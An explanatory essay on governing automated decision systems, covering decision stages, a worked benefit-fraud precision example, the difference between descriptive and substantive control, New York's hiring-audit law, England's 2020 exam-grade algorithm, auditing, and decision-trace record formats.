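# What counts as governance of automated decision systems: tracing, drift monitoring, explanation, autonomy limits and rollback

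## How an automated system reaches a decision

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a decision, or into a score or recommendation that largely settles one. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public authorities use them to work out who qualifies for social benefits. The term covers systems with and without artificial intelligence, as it does in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

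Legal concern about automated decisions predates the current technology. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 European directive extended the idea to automated decisions about individuals in general.

### The stages of a decision

Most systems follow a similar sequence. An organisation collects data about a case. Software converts the data into features, which are measurable inputs to a model or a set of rules, such as declared income or months since the last claim. The model or the rules combine the features, often into a score. A threshold, the score at which the decision changes, turns the score into an outcome. The outcome leads to an action, such as a letter or a stopped payment, and the person affected may be able to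 appeal.

A programme to prevent falls among older people, run by a local authority in England, had nearly all of these stages. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a study from the universities of Oxford and Bristol, describes the system, and one researcher spent five months on the project team. The data were case notes, the free text that social care staff write about the people they help. A language-processing program searched the notes for signs of risk, such as the word "fall", and produced a table of risks for each person. A model used combinations of those risks as features to calculate the probability that a fall risk would appear in a person's notes within the next nine months, and the system selected everyone above a set threshold. After checks to exclude people who had died, lived in residential care or were under 65, the list went to a call centre, whose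 staff asked each person a fixed set of questions and offered suitable help, such as exercise classes or a home safety assessment.

The model's target here was a fall recorded in the notes, so falls at home that people never mentioned to a social worker were left out. The council also could not check how the notes became features, because the technology supplier treated the language-processing program as its intellectual property and only the supplier could see inside it.

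The team also disagreed about which step in the sequence was the decision. Members often reminded one another that a person on the telephone, not the system, decided what care anyone received. A colleague who dealt with data privacy thought that passing the list to the call centre was itself a decision. The system seems to play a much larger part in the earlier step of determining who is eligible at all, because nobody telephones the people the model leaves off the list.

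The same difficulty arises when software only advises. The EDPS paper points out that the system has already determined which data are relevant and what to infer from them before a person receives its recommendation. A person who accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it has in effect let the machine decide. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final custody decisions, but they frequently followed the tool. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, Rijo reports.

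### Rules, models, mixtures and agents

A rule engine applies conditions that people wrote down, such as that a household with income above a certain limit receives nothing. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone who has the rules and the inputs can work out the result by hand. That makes a rule engine easier to check than most alternatives, but not safer in itself. The software that adjusted the stabiliser on the Boeing 737 MAX used no machine learning, and it was among the main causes of two crashes that killed 346 people.

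In a statistical model, a training procedure derives the decision rule from past cases by finding the weights on each feature that best reproduce the known outcomes. The model usually outputs a probability or a score, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision. Flaws in the past cases tend to carry over to the model. In 2018, Amazon came under scrutiny for a recruiting tool that scored applicants from one to five. The tool consistently marked women down because the company had built it on historical data from an industry that mostly employed men.

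Many working systems combine rules with a model. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes one with legal constraints at the top, the organisation's own policies below them and the model's score at the bottom. The score and the current threshold serve as evidence for the rules, but a match with a hard legal rule overrides any score. Where rules conflict, a regulatory rejection takes precedence over a risk block, and a block takes precedence over an approval. Anyone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which layer produced it, because disputing the score won't help if a legal rule caused the refusal.

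The type of system also limits what a record of a decision can show. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format for such records and claims that it allows a full causal reconstruction of decisions by rule-based and mixed systems. For a pure machine-learning system, the format captures the input, the output and who authorised the use of the result, but not the model's internal reasoning.

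An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses other programs, called tools, to look up records, send messages or change entries. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a fairly restrained agent that a company uses for customer service. The agent's software fetches permitted details about the customer and feeds them to a rule engine. It places the matching rules ahead of material from a general store of answers, and the language model then answers, asks the customer a question or hands the case to a person. Other agents have much more freedom to act. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, lists three things that go wrong as agents take over: the decision spreads across many steps, the evidence for it scatters, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. When a system compares a score with a threshold, the outcome can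 be traced to that comparison, whereas an agent's refusal may depend on which file it opened several steps earlier.

### A worked example: the benefit-fraud screen

This example uses an invented city and invented figures. The city receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A software company has supplied a screening system that scores each claim and flags those above a threshold. A flag stops payment. The system flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones.

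| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 1,960 | 96,040 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 3,360 | 96,640 | 100,000 |

A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and there are 1,960 of these a year, or about 38 a week. The 600 fraudulent claims that the system misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 1,400 out of 3,360, or 41.7%. More than half of the people whose payments stop therefore made honest claims, although the system wrongly flags only one honest claim in fifty.

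The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. Written out as shares of all claims:

precision = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.014 / 0.0336 = 0.417

If 10% of claims were fraudulent instead of 2%, the same software with the same error rates would produce 7,000 correct flags and 1,800 wrong ones, a precision of 79.5%. Precision depends on the population as well as the software, so a figure from one city may not apply in another.

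Overall accuracy is even less useful. The screen is right on 97.4% of claims, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right on 98%.

Raising the threshold would stop fewer honest claims but let more fraud through, and lowering it would do the reverse. At the present setting, the city stops 1.4 honest claims for every fraudulent one it catches. Whether that is acceptable is a policy question, even though the software stores the answer as a single number, the threshold. The city can investigate the 3,360 flagged claims to find out which are fraudulent, but it cannot tell the 600 frauds it missed from the honest claims it let through.

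### Where an outsider can learn something, and where change it

In one of the 1,960 claims, an employer paid a worker two months' wages in March, so the payroll record shows an income well above the one on the claim. The model gives the claim a score of 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.80, and the payment stops. The EDPS paper uses almost this situation, income records that conflict with declared income, as an example of what a welfare system should pass to a human operator, but the city's screen treats it only as a high score.

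| Stage | What happens | What the claimant could learn | What the claimant could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The payroll record shows double pay in March | The data the city holds, on request | A wrong or misleading entry, if the claimant spots it in time |
| Features | Software computes the gap between declared and recorded income | Little, unless the city or the supplier publishes the list | Nothing |
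| Model | The model weighs the gap with other features | The general logic, on request | Nothing |
| Score | 0.83 | The number, if the city keeps and discloses it | Nothing |
| Threshold | 0.80 | The number, if the city discloses it | Nothing |
| Action | The payment stops | That it has stopped, from a letter or a bank balance | Nothing beforehand |
| Effect | The rent falls due | More than the city knows | Only how bad it gets, by borrowing or going without |
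| Appeal | The claimant sends in payslips | The reasons, if the appeal body insists on them | This one decision |

The entries about learning are optimistic in places. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the EU's law on artificial intelligence, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which can make it hard to assess whether someone applying for a public benefit was treated unfairly. Suppliers may also invoke trade secrecy. According to Rijo, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an organisation cannot refuse to answer simply by invoking trade secrecy and must submit its argument to the competent authority or a court. An auditor or a judge may therefore be able to learn more of what the middle rows describe than a claimant can.

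Opportunities to change anything are much scarcer, and they come at the start and end of the process. People can correct their data in time only if they know that it contains an error and that a screen is about to run. An appeal comes after the payment has stopped, and a successful one corrects a single claim but leaves the threshold and the model's weights unchanged for the other 1,959. The city can move the threshold and the supplier can retrain the model, but nothing described so far lets outsiders force them to.

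### The laws and their dates

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018 and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Amendments to the GDPR are pending, and the member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The digital-rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an earlier Council draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). The EU AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some that govern access to essential public services. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation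 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That is probably the date that matters for a screen like the city's. California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses, not city benefit offices. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

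## What separates control from description

If the city published every number behind its benefit-fraud screen, people would know more about the system but would have no new way to change it. The same 1,960 honest claimants would still lose their payments each year.

Descriptive governance records what a system is or did, in documents, registers, dashboards and logs, but provides no way to change a decision or its effects. Substantive governance can change them when the system departs from a standard. The same document can be part of either kind, depending on whether someone can use it to make such a change. A log that nobody opens is descriptive. It becomes part of substantive governance once an appeal officer reads it and can restore a payment because of what it contains.

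### Four conditions for control

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, describes control as a combination of setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. A thermostat does all three with a set temperature, a thermometer and a boiler switch, and it stops controlling the room if any of them fails. For automated decisions, it helps to split modifying behaviour into authority and timing, which gives four conditions: a standard, information about departures from it, authority to act on that information, and an effect in time to matter.

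Without a standard, nobody can tell an acceptable result from a failure. The city's screen stops 2% of honest claims, but the city has never set a limit that would show whether that is too many. A limit of 1.5% would allow the screen to stop 1,470 honest claims a year, 490 fewer than it stops now. A standard can also be qualitative, as when an appeal officer asks whether a decision was reasonable, although two officers may apply it differently.

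A standard can't be enforced if nobody can detect violations of it. The city couldn't enforce a limit on missed fraud, for example, until it paid to investigate a random sample of the claims that the screen let through. About six in every thousand of those claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 1,000 would give only a rough estimate of missed fraud.

Authority needs its own place on the list because, in an organisation, the person who notices a problem often cannot correct it, whereas a thermostat's thermometer is wired to its switch. In their guidance for companies, *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) distinguish control, which is management's power to delegate and instruct, from monitoring, which is the awareness that lets managers use that power. Both can break down when software replaces front-line staff. Managers may not know how to state an objective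 precisely enough for a machine, and they may be unable to read the rules the machine derives. Suppose an analyst at the city notices that double pay in March keeps setting off false flags. Only the supplier can change the feature, and only the head of the benefits department can move the threshold. If neither has to answer the analyst, the problem goes uncorrected.

Modifying a system's behaviour requires the power to do so, so authority is already logically implied. It is listed separately because organisations often build the monitoring and assume that the power to respond will follow.

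An otherwise complete control can still fail if it acts too late. If officials review the screen's errors once a month, some 160 honest claimants will have lost payments before anyone looks. Whether that is too late depends on the effect. Back pay can make up for a short delay, but it does not reverse an eviction. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) similarly argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that control over an AI agent's actions has to operate at the moment of action. Limits on the data an agent may open do not determine what it may do with its tools.

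When all four conditions hold, someone can correct the system, but the conditions don't guarantee that this person will do so or that the standard is a good one.

### The removal test

A simple thought experiment shows whether a mechanism has any effect. Take the mechanism away, hold everything else fixed, and ask whether any decision or effect would differ in some plausible circumstance. If Y stands for the decisions and their effects, and c for the circumstances, a mechanism passes when

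Y(with the mechanism, c) ≠ Y(without the mechanism, c) for at least one plausible c

The word "plausible" keeps the test from being too loose or too strict. If any imaginable circumstance counted, everything would pass, because someone could always stumble on a forgotten document and act on it. But a test that counted only past events would fail a fire alarm in a building that had never burned.

The table shows how the test applies to six mechanisms the city might have. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and test results.

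| Mechanism | If the city removed it | What would give it an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public register | Payments stop as before | A rule that an unregistered system may not stop payments |
| Impact assessment written after the purchase | The same system runs at the same threshold | Writing it before the purchase, for an official who can refuse to buy |
| Model card from the supplier | Payments stop as before | A contract that lets the city suspend the screen outside the listed uses |
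| Dashboard that nobody must answer | Probably no change | A named official who must respond when a figure passes a limit |
| Stop button that nobody may press | No change | Permission to press it, and protection for whoever does |
| Automatic halt that has never gone off | Possibly a great deal | Nothing more, if it works and something could plausibly trigger it |

The dashboard is a borderline case. A conscientious manager may check it every morning and raise the threshold without any duty to do so. If that is plausible in the office concerned, the dashboard counts as control, but its effect will end when the manager leaves. The stop button has the same defect as token human review, where a person looks at each decision but isn't free to change it.

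A control that has never triggered is harder to judge, because there may have been no fault to catch or the control may be unable to catch one. Suppose the city installs a rule that suspends all automatic payment stops when the number of flags in a week exceeds a limit. The screen normally flags about 65 claims a week. With the limit at 130, the rule would catch a faulty payroll feed that made thousands of incomes look too high. With the limit at 2,500, it would almost never act, because the city receives only about 1,900 claims a week. Until such a fault occurred, both rules would appear in an annual report as installed and never triggered. The city can tell them apart by comparing the limit with the weekly number of claims, and by feeding in false data to see whether payments continue.

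Duplicate controls can also make the test misleading. If two independent rules would each halt the screen, removing either one seems to change nothing. The test should therefore include plausible circumstances in which the other rule fails.

Passing the test shows only that a mechanism has influence, which is less than control. Suppose the city buys a poor system because of a reassuring model card, and would have bought something else without it. The card passes the test because it changed the decision, but it corrected nothing. The four conditions are still needed to determine whether a mechanism's influence counteracts departures from a standard.

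New York City keeps a register of the first kind in the table. The city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a state audit of the city's AI governance. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that this year's report documented a record number of tools. A longer list gives journalists and residents more to ask about, but it affects decisions only if an agency faces consequences for what it lists or leaves out.

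### New York's hiring law

New York City has also produced some of the best evidence on disclosure rules. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

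The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. A rule of thumb in American discrimination law is that a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is an early attempt to measure the law's effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had posted a notice. The researchers chose mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid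 work.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so it can cover one employer and not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up questions said it did not. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance".

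The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because a low ratio can help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for failing to publish is at most $547,500 a year by the study's estimate. Selective publication probably explains much of why the results look so good, although the data cannot prove it.

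Even a complete set of reports could mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's official example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers before calculating impact ratios. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women for one job, and 30 men and 50 women for the other. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less-selected sex. When the data are merged, the selection rate is 80 out of 200 for both sexes, which gives a ratio of 1 and shows no disparity.

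In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

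Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. A review of that group could find faults in the audits but could not identify employers that had published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways of looking for violations on its own initiative. Its reply is not very persuasive, because an agency that learns of violations through complaints, and does not receive most of them, will have little evidence of non-compliance whatever employers do. According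 to *Null Compliance*, the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors could make employers publish their audits, but they could not act against a published ratio of 0.6 under this law, because it sets no standard that ratio would breach.

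### The 2020 exam grades

England's 2020 school exams present a different problem, because the people in charge had a clear standard and the software largely met it. The government cancelled the exams in March because of Covid-19. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades whose distribution would resemble that of earlier years. In *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, Ozga, Baird and colleagues use documents and 16 interviews to reconstruct what followed.

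Ofqual tested 11 statistical models by checking how well each would have predicted the 2019 results. The one it chose began with each school's past results in each subject and adjusted them for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the ranking determined who received which of the available grades. A brilliant pupil at a school where few had done well before was therefore unlikely to receive a top grade.

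Ofqual also had an outside advisory group of assessment experts, school representatives and officials. Jo-Anne Baird, a co-author of the study, was a member. The group advised on the choice of model, but the instruction to hold grades down had come from the minister. That summer, Baird told the journalist Laurie Clarke that politicians set the remit and Ofqual worked within it.

The group had some say in how the model worked, through its chair. The minutes of Ofqual's *Emergency Board Meeting* (2020) show that in May the board delegated final decisions about the model's operation to one of its directors, "in discussion with" the chair. But neither the chair nor the group could change the model's purpose or decide that England should not use it. American bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people who have the standing to get a model changed, and the group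 lacked that standing on the most important question.

The regulators also had too little information about individual grades. Ofqual and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland checked their results mainly in aggregate, and found that the gaps between groups of pupils had not widened. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that few people looked at individual grades before results day. The regulators expected appeals to deal with any errors. In England, the board's papers in May proposed that only schools could appeal, mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or passed on the wrong grade. Those grounds did not cover a pupil whose data were correct but whose grade was absurd.

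Warnings came before the results. Education Business' *Flaws in algorithm warning ignored a month ago* (2020) relayed reports at the time that someone had told Ofqual at least a month earlier that the formula was volatile and might produce erratic results. Sir Jon Coles later told the UK's Covid inquiry that Williamson had been warned the grades would be seriously unfair. Coles said Williamson replied that this might be right but it was too late to do anything. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying so, the education magazine Tes reported. If Coles is right, the information had reached the person with the most authority, and only the timing condition failed.

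Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and nearly 36% of grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. After four days of protest, the government abandoned the model and used the teachers' grades, which raised the share of top grades from 25.2% to an estimated 37.7%. It was still unclear who was in charge. At a House of Commons hearing, a committee chair listed that week's conflicting announcements and suggested to Ofqual that perhaps no single authority had made the final decision.

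There had been plenty of control over whether grades matched last year's distribution, which was the minister's standard, but until the results were out there was almost none over whether each pupil got a fair grade, which was what pupils cared about. The four conditions always apply to a particular standard, and an organisation can meet them all for one standard while neglecting another.

### In defence of description

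The exam reversal is also evidence that disclosure can be effective. Publicity forced the government to change course within days, although no official procedure provided for it. Disclosure often works by giving journalists, campaigners and courts something to act on. In those cases it passes the removal test, because the court or the minister would not have acted without it. The other conditions still have to hold. In August 2020 every pupil learned of the result on the same day, could compare it with a teacher's judgement, and had an obvious minister to blame. The city's screen wrongly stops 38 payments a week, and the people affected have no reason to know about one another. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some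 of those it harms without redress. In practice, publication rarely helps such people get to court.

Records can also deter, because an official who knows that an auditor may read the log has a reason to behave differently from the start. The log does not show this effect, but the removal test can account for it if "everything else" does not include the official's behaviour. There is some evidence of deterrence from New York City. In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city because of Local Law 144, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It would therefore be too harsh to call the law purely descriptive, since it deterred some employers from using the tools. Whether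 that made hiring fairer is unknown, because employers do not have to publish figures for the human reviewers who took over.

Deterrence also depends on employers believing that someone will check. It may have been strongest in the law's first months, when employers could not yet know how little checking the department would do. They had a much better idea after the Comptroller's audit, although the department's larger budget may restore some of the deterrent effect.

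Another defence of explanation is that people are owed an account of how an institution treated them, even if the account changes nothing. This seems right. A claimant who learns that double pay in March triggered the stop is better off than one who gets only a form letter, and a public authority that explains itself shows some respect for the people it governs. But an explanation is not a form of control. An organisation can also owe people a way to correct mistakes, and it should not offer an explanation as a substitute.

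Engineers and auditors tend to point out that every control needs documentation. An appeal officer cannot overturn the March decision without a record of the inputs, and the city cannot return to last year's model if nobody kept a copy. By the removal test, the record is part of a substantive arrangement, because the appeal fails without it. But this holds only for records that some control uses. Much paperwork is compliance evidence, which shows that someone followed a procedure but may not help anyone find out whether a decision was right. An organisation that defends a document on these grounds should be able to name who would use it and which decision it would help them change.

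### Auditing as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against mistaking checks for control in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. The new audits often examined an organisation's systems for managing its work, such as policies, targets and internal reviews, rather than the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Some produced paperwork that satisfied the auditors without changing daily practice, while others reshaped their work around what the auditors could measure. In both cases the audit provided reassurance, which is why Power called it a ritual of verification.

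The critique applies to parts of Local Law 144. The rules let an employer publish a ratio merged from many jobs and leave out small groups, and its report will still look complete. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted a fifth of all impact ratios because a group made up less than 2% of the data, and that most of the omissions concerned indigenous groups.

Defenders of auditing accept much of this. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) studies audits that compare an organisation's conduct with a set of ethical principles. Mökander warns that claiming to have audited a system may do more harm than good by giving "a false sense of security", at least while auditors have no agreed methods, but still considers audits worthwhile because regular procedures and openness support good management, early examination can find risks before they cause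 harm, and an independent auditor can judge the organisation more objectively. After spending 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent such an audit, Mökander concluded that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some of the risks. AstraZeneca also funded the research. This does not invalidate the conclusion, but a single willing company is a favourable setting for an audit.

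The Comptroller's audit of New York is perhaps better evidence for the defence. Besides asking whether the department had a complaints procedure, the audit staff telephoned the complaints line and found that most of the calls were misrouted. They also repeated the department's own reviews and got a different answer. The department then promised changes that it had not made in the previous two years. But it rejected the recommendations to look for violations, which shows the limits of the audit's authority.

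Power's objection and Mökander's defence can each be right about a different kind of audit, and the city could commission either. An auditor might confirm that the supplier has a fairness policy and that staff have completed their training. The city would then file the report and keep using the screen unchanged. Or the auditor might investigate 500 flagged claims and find that about 290 were honest. If the city's contract suspends automatic stops whenever more than half the flags in such a sample are wrong, payments would resume for people who would otherwise have lost them.

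## Tracing data and decisions

An appeal officer reconsidering one of the city's stopped claims has to find out what the screen did weeks or months earlier. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, an employer may have corrected the payroll record, and the head of the benefits department may have changed the threshold. Unless the software recorded the model, payroll record and threshold it used that day, the officer can only guess why the claim was stopped.

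### Lineage, provenance, logs and traces

Data lineage is the path data took from source to use, including every conversion on the way. For the March claim, it runs from the employer's payroll return, through the city's copy, to the feature that measures the gap between declared and recorded income. Provenance is where an item came from and who or what worked on it. The two terms overlap, and engineers often use them interchangeably.

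An event log lists a system's actions in chronological order. It may contain dozens of entries about one claim without connecting them. A decision trace records what someone needs to reconstruct a single decision: the inputs, model version, score, threshold, rules, human action and time. Darapaneni and colleagues would extend the trace past the decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. That seems right for a benefit office, where the harm comes from the missed payment rather than the score.

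Good records can support three abilities. The most basic is replay, which means running the same model on the same inputs and getting the same output. Replay requires a stored copy of everything that shaped the result, so Morgan (2026) proposes that organisations package the versions of the model, data and policies together. A replay of the March claim would give 0.83 again and stop the payment again. That confirms that the software behaved consistently, but not that the decision was right.

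Reconstruction means finding out what led to the decision. The officer would need to know that double pay in March had raised the score, that a rule had triggered a stop based on that score, and who had set the threshold at 0.80.

Judging adequacy means asking whether the process was good enough. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives as examples whether the right data was available, whether the model was fit for its purpose and whether the conditions for an override had been met. The officer might ask whether one month's payroll figure should ever be enough to stop a payment, but can't answer that from a trace without a standard to compare it with.

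Tracing a decision, reproducing it and explaining it are separate abilities, and an organisation can have one without the others. Rerunning a statistical model may give exactly the same result even though nobody can say why it produced that result. An AI agent may give a different answer on each run, even when its log lists every file it opened.

In *Outlining Traceability*, an older account that covers more than individual decisions, Kroll (2021) argued that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. A trace of the March claim would contain the 0.80 threshold, but the reason for choosing it would be in meeting minutes or a supplier's test report. An officer who can't get from the trace to those documents can check only whether the screen applied the threshold, not whether the threshold made sense.

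### The Decision Event Schema

These records usually sit in separate systems. The model's software logs the score, the rule engine logs the rules, and the payment system logs the stop. Solozobov proposes a standard format, the Decision Event Schema, that combines them into one record with six parts.

| Part | What it records | In the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision | The payroll record and the declared income |
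| Decision logic | Rules, model version, model output, and how they combined | A score of 0.83 and the rule that stops payment above 0.80 |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that supplied or received results | The payroll feed and the payment system |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness and age of the data, known defects | The payroll data's age, and any warning about irregular pay |
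| Human override record | Whether a person changed the output, who, why and how quickly | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, and a code that reveals later changes | The moment of the stop and its place in the log |

Each part is meant to counter one way records deteriorate. The override record, for example, guards against interventions becoming so routine that nobody reviews them. When a person overrides the system, the record must include both outputs, the person's role and the reason. It also has a field for the time taken, and a very short time may suggest that the reviewer barely looked.

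Solozobov describes a failure in which a fraud model scores a transaction at 0.72, below the 0.75 threshold for human review. The transaction goes through and later proves to be fraudulent. A replay would return 0.72 and let it through again. An investigator has to ask whether the model scored the transaction correctly, whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold for that type of transaction, and whether the model and the threshold worked badly together. If the customer's recent activity had not yet reached the model, the score was too low and the data feed needs repair. If the data was complete but the transaction belonged to a riskier type, the threshold may be wrong. Different departments often own the model and the rules, so without a common record each can blame the other.

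The schema could fail in this case. To save space, it allows three levels of detail. The lightest has ten required fields, including the outcome, the time and whether anyone overrode the system, but not the inputs or the model's score. Fuller records are for decisions that cross a threshold or raise an alarm. A transaction at 0.72 does neither, so its record might show only that the system let it through. But Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision by a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. That advice is sound for anyone who wants to study missed cases, because nobody knows in advance which cases the system will miss.

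Even a complete trace records only the data the system received, which may be wrong. Solozobov describes a transaction that would score 0.85 on correct data but scores 0.62 on stale data, so its record looks exactly like that of a harmless transaction. Wrongly flagged cases are easier to find if people appeal, but Solozobov notes that people whose benefits stop automatically may have no accessible way to appeal. Their cases then stay in the archive as apparently correct decisions.

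### Compliance evidence and governance evidence

Solozobov distinguishes compliance evidence from governance evidence, which lets an outsider judge whether the decision process was adequate to the risks. Governance evidence must date from the time of the decision and allow the decision to be reconstructed and evaluated. The payroll entry, score and threshold behind a stopped payment could be governance evidence. A training certificate is compliance evidence because it shows only that staff followed a procedure.

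American law has a similar requirement about timing. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies later. A record that the city wrote after a complaint might be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell it from an excuse.

Brandes also tested how much software can check about a record's quality. The test used three invented decision records and 164 altered copies, each with a single defect. Automatic validation against the record's format rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, limits and route of appeal were blank. The test covered only one format, which Brandes had designed, and doesn't give an error rate for real records, but it shows how an organisation could report that its records are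 complete even when they are useless to an appeal officer.

Real records can have the same weakness. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. Brandes classified 25 such statements from 25 platforms with a language model and checked its work. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and the platforms' standard fields did contain other information.

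Solozobov concedes that the Decision Event Schema could also become a formality. Staff can enter the same phrase as the reason for every override, and the record will still be valid.

### Rules, models and agents compared

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* also compares four types of system by how many of the six parts they produce without extra logging or analysis. The comparison is an analytical assessment, not a field test, by one author who also designed the schema. The last column counts a part as half when extra tools could recover it.

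| Type of system | Parts produced by design | Share | Share with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Statistical model with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| AI agents that delegate to one another | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Mixed systems score higher than statistical models with human review, even though they may involve less human judgement. Their rules produce explicit thresholds and structured reasons for escalating a case, whereas human reviewers may not record their reasons.

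The ranking is more believable than the scores, because a statistical model's score rises from 0.17 to 0.58 once partial credit counts. Partial credit assumes extra logging, but much of that is ordinary engineering. Decision logic is the only part a statistical model provides by design, because its weights are stored and give the same result each time. This makes it possible to replay a decision, but a caseworker can't read the reason for it from the weights.

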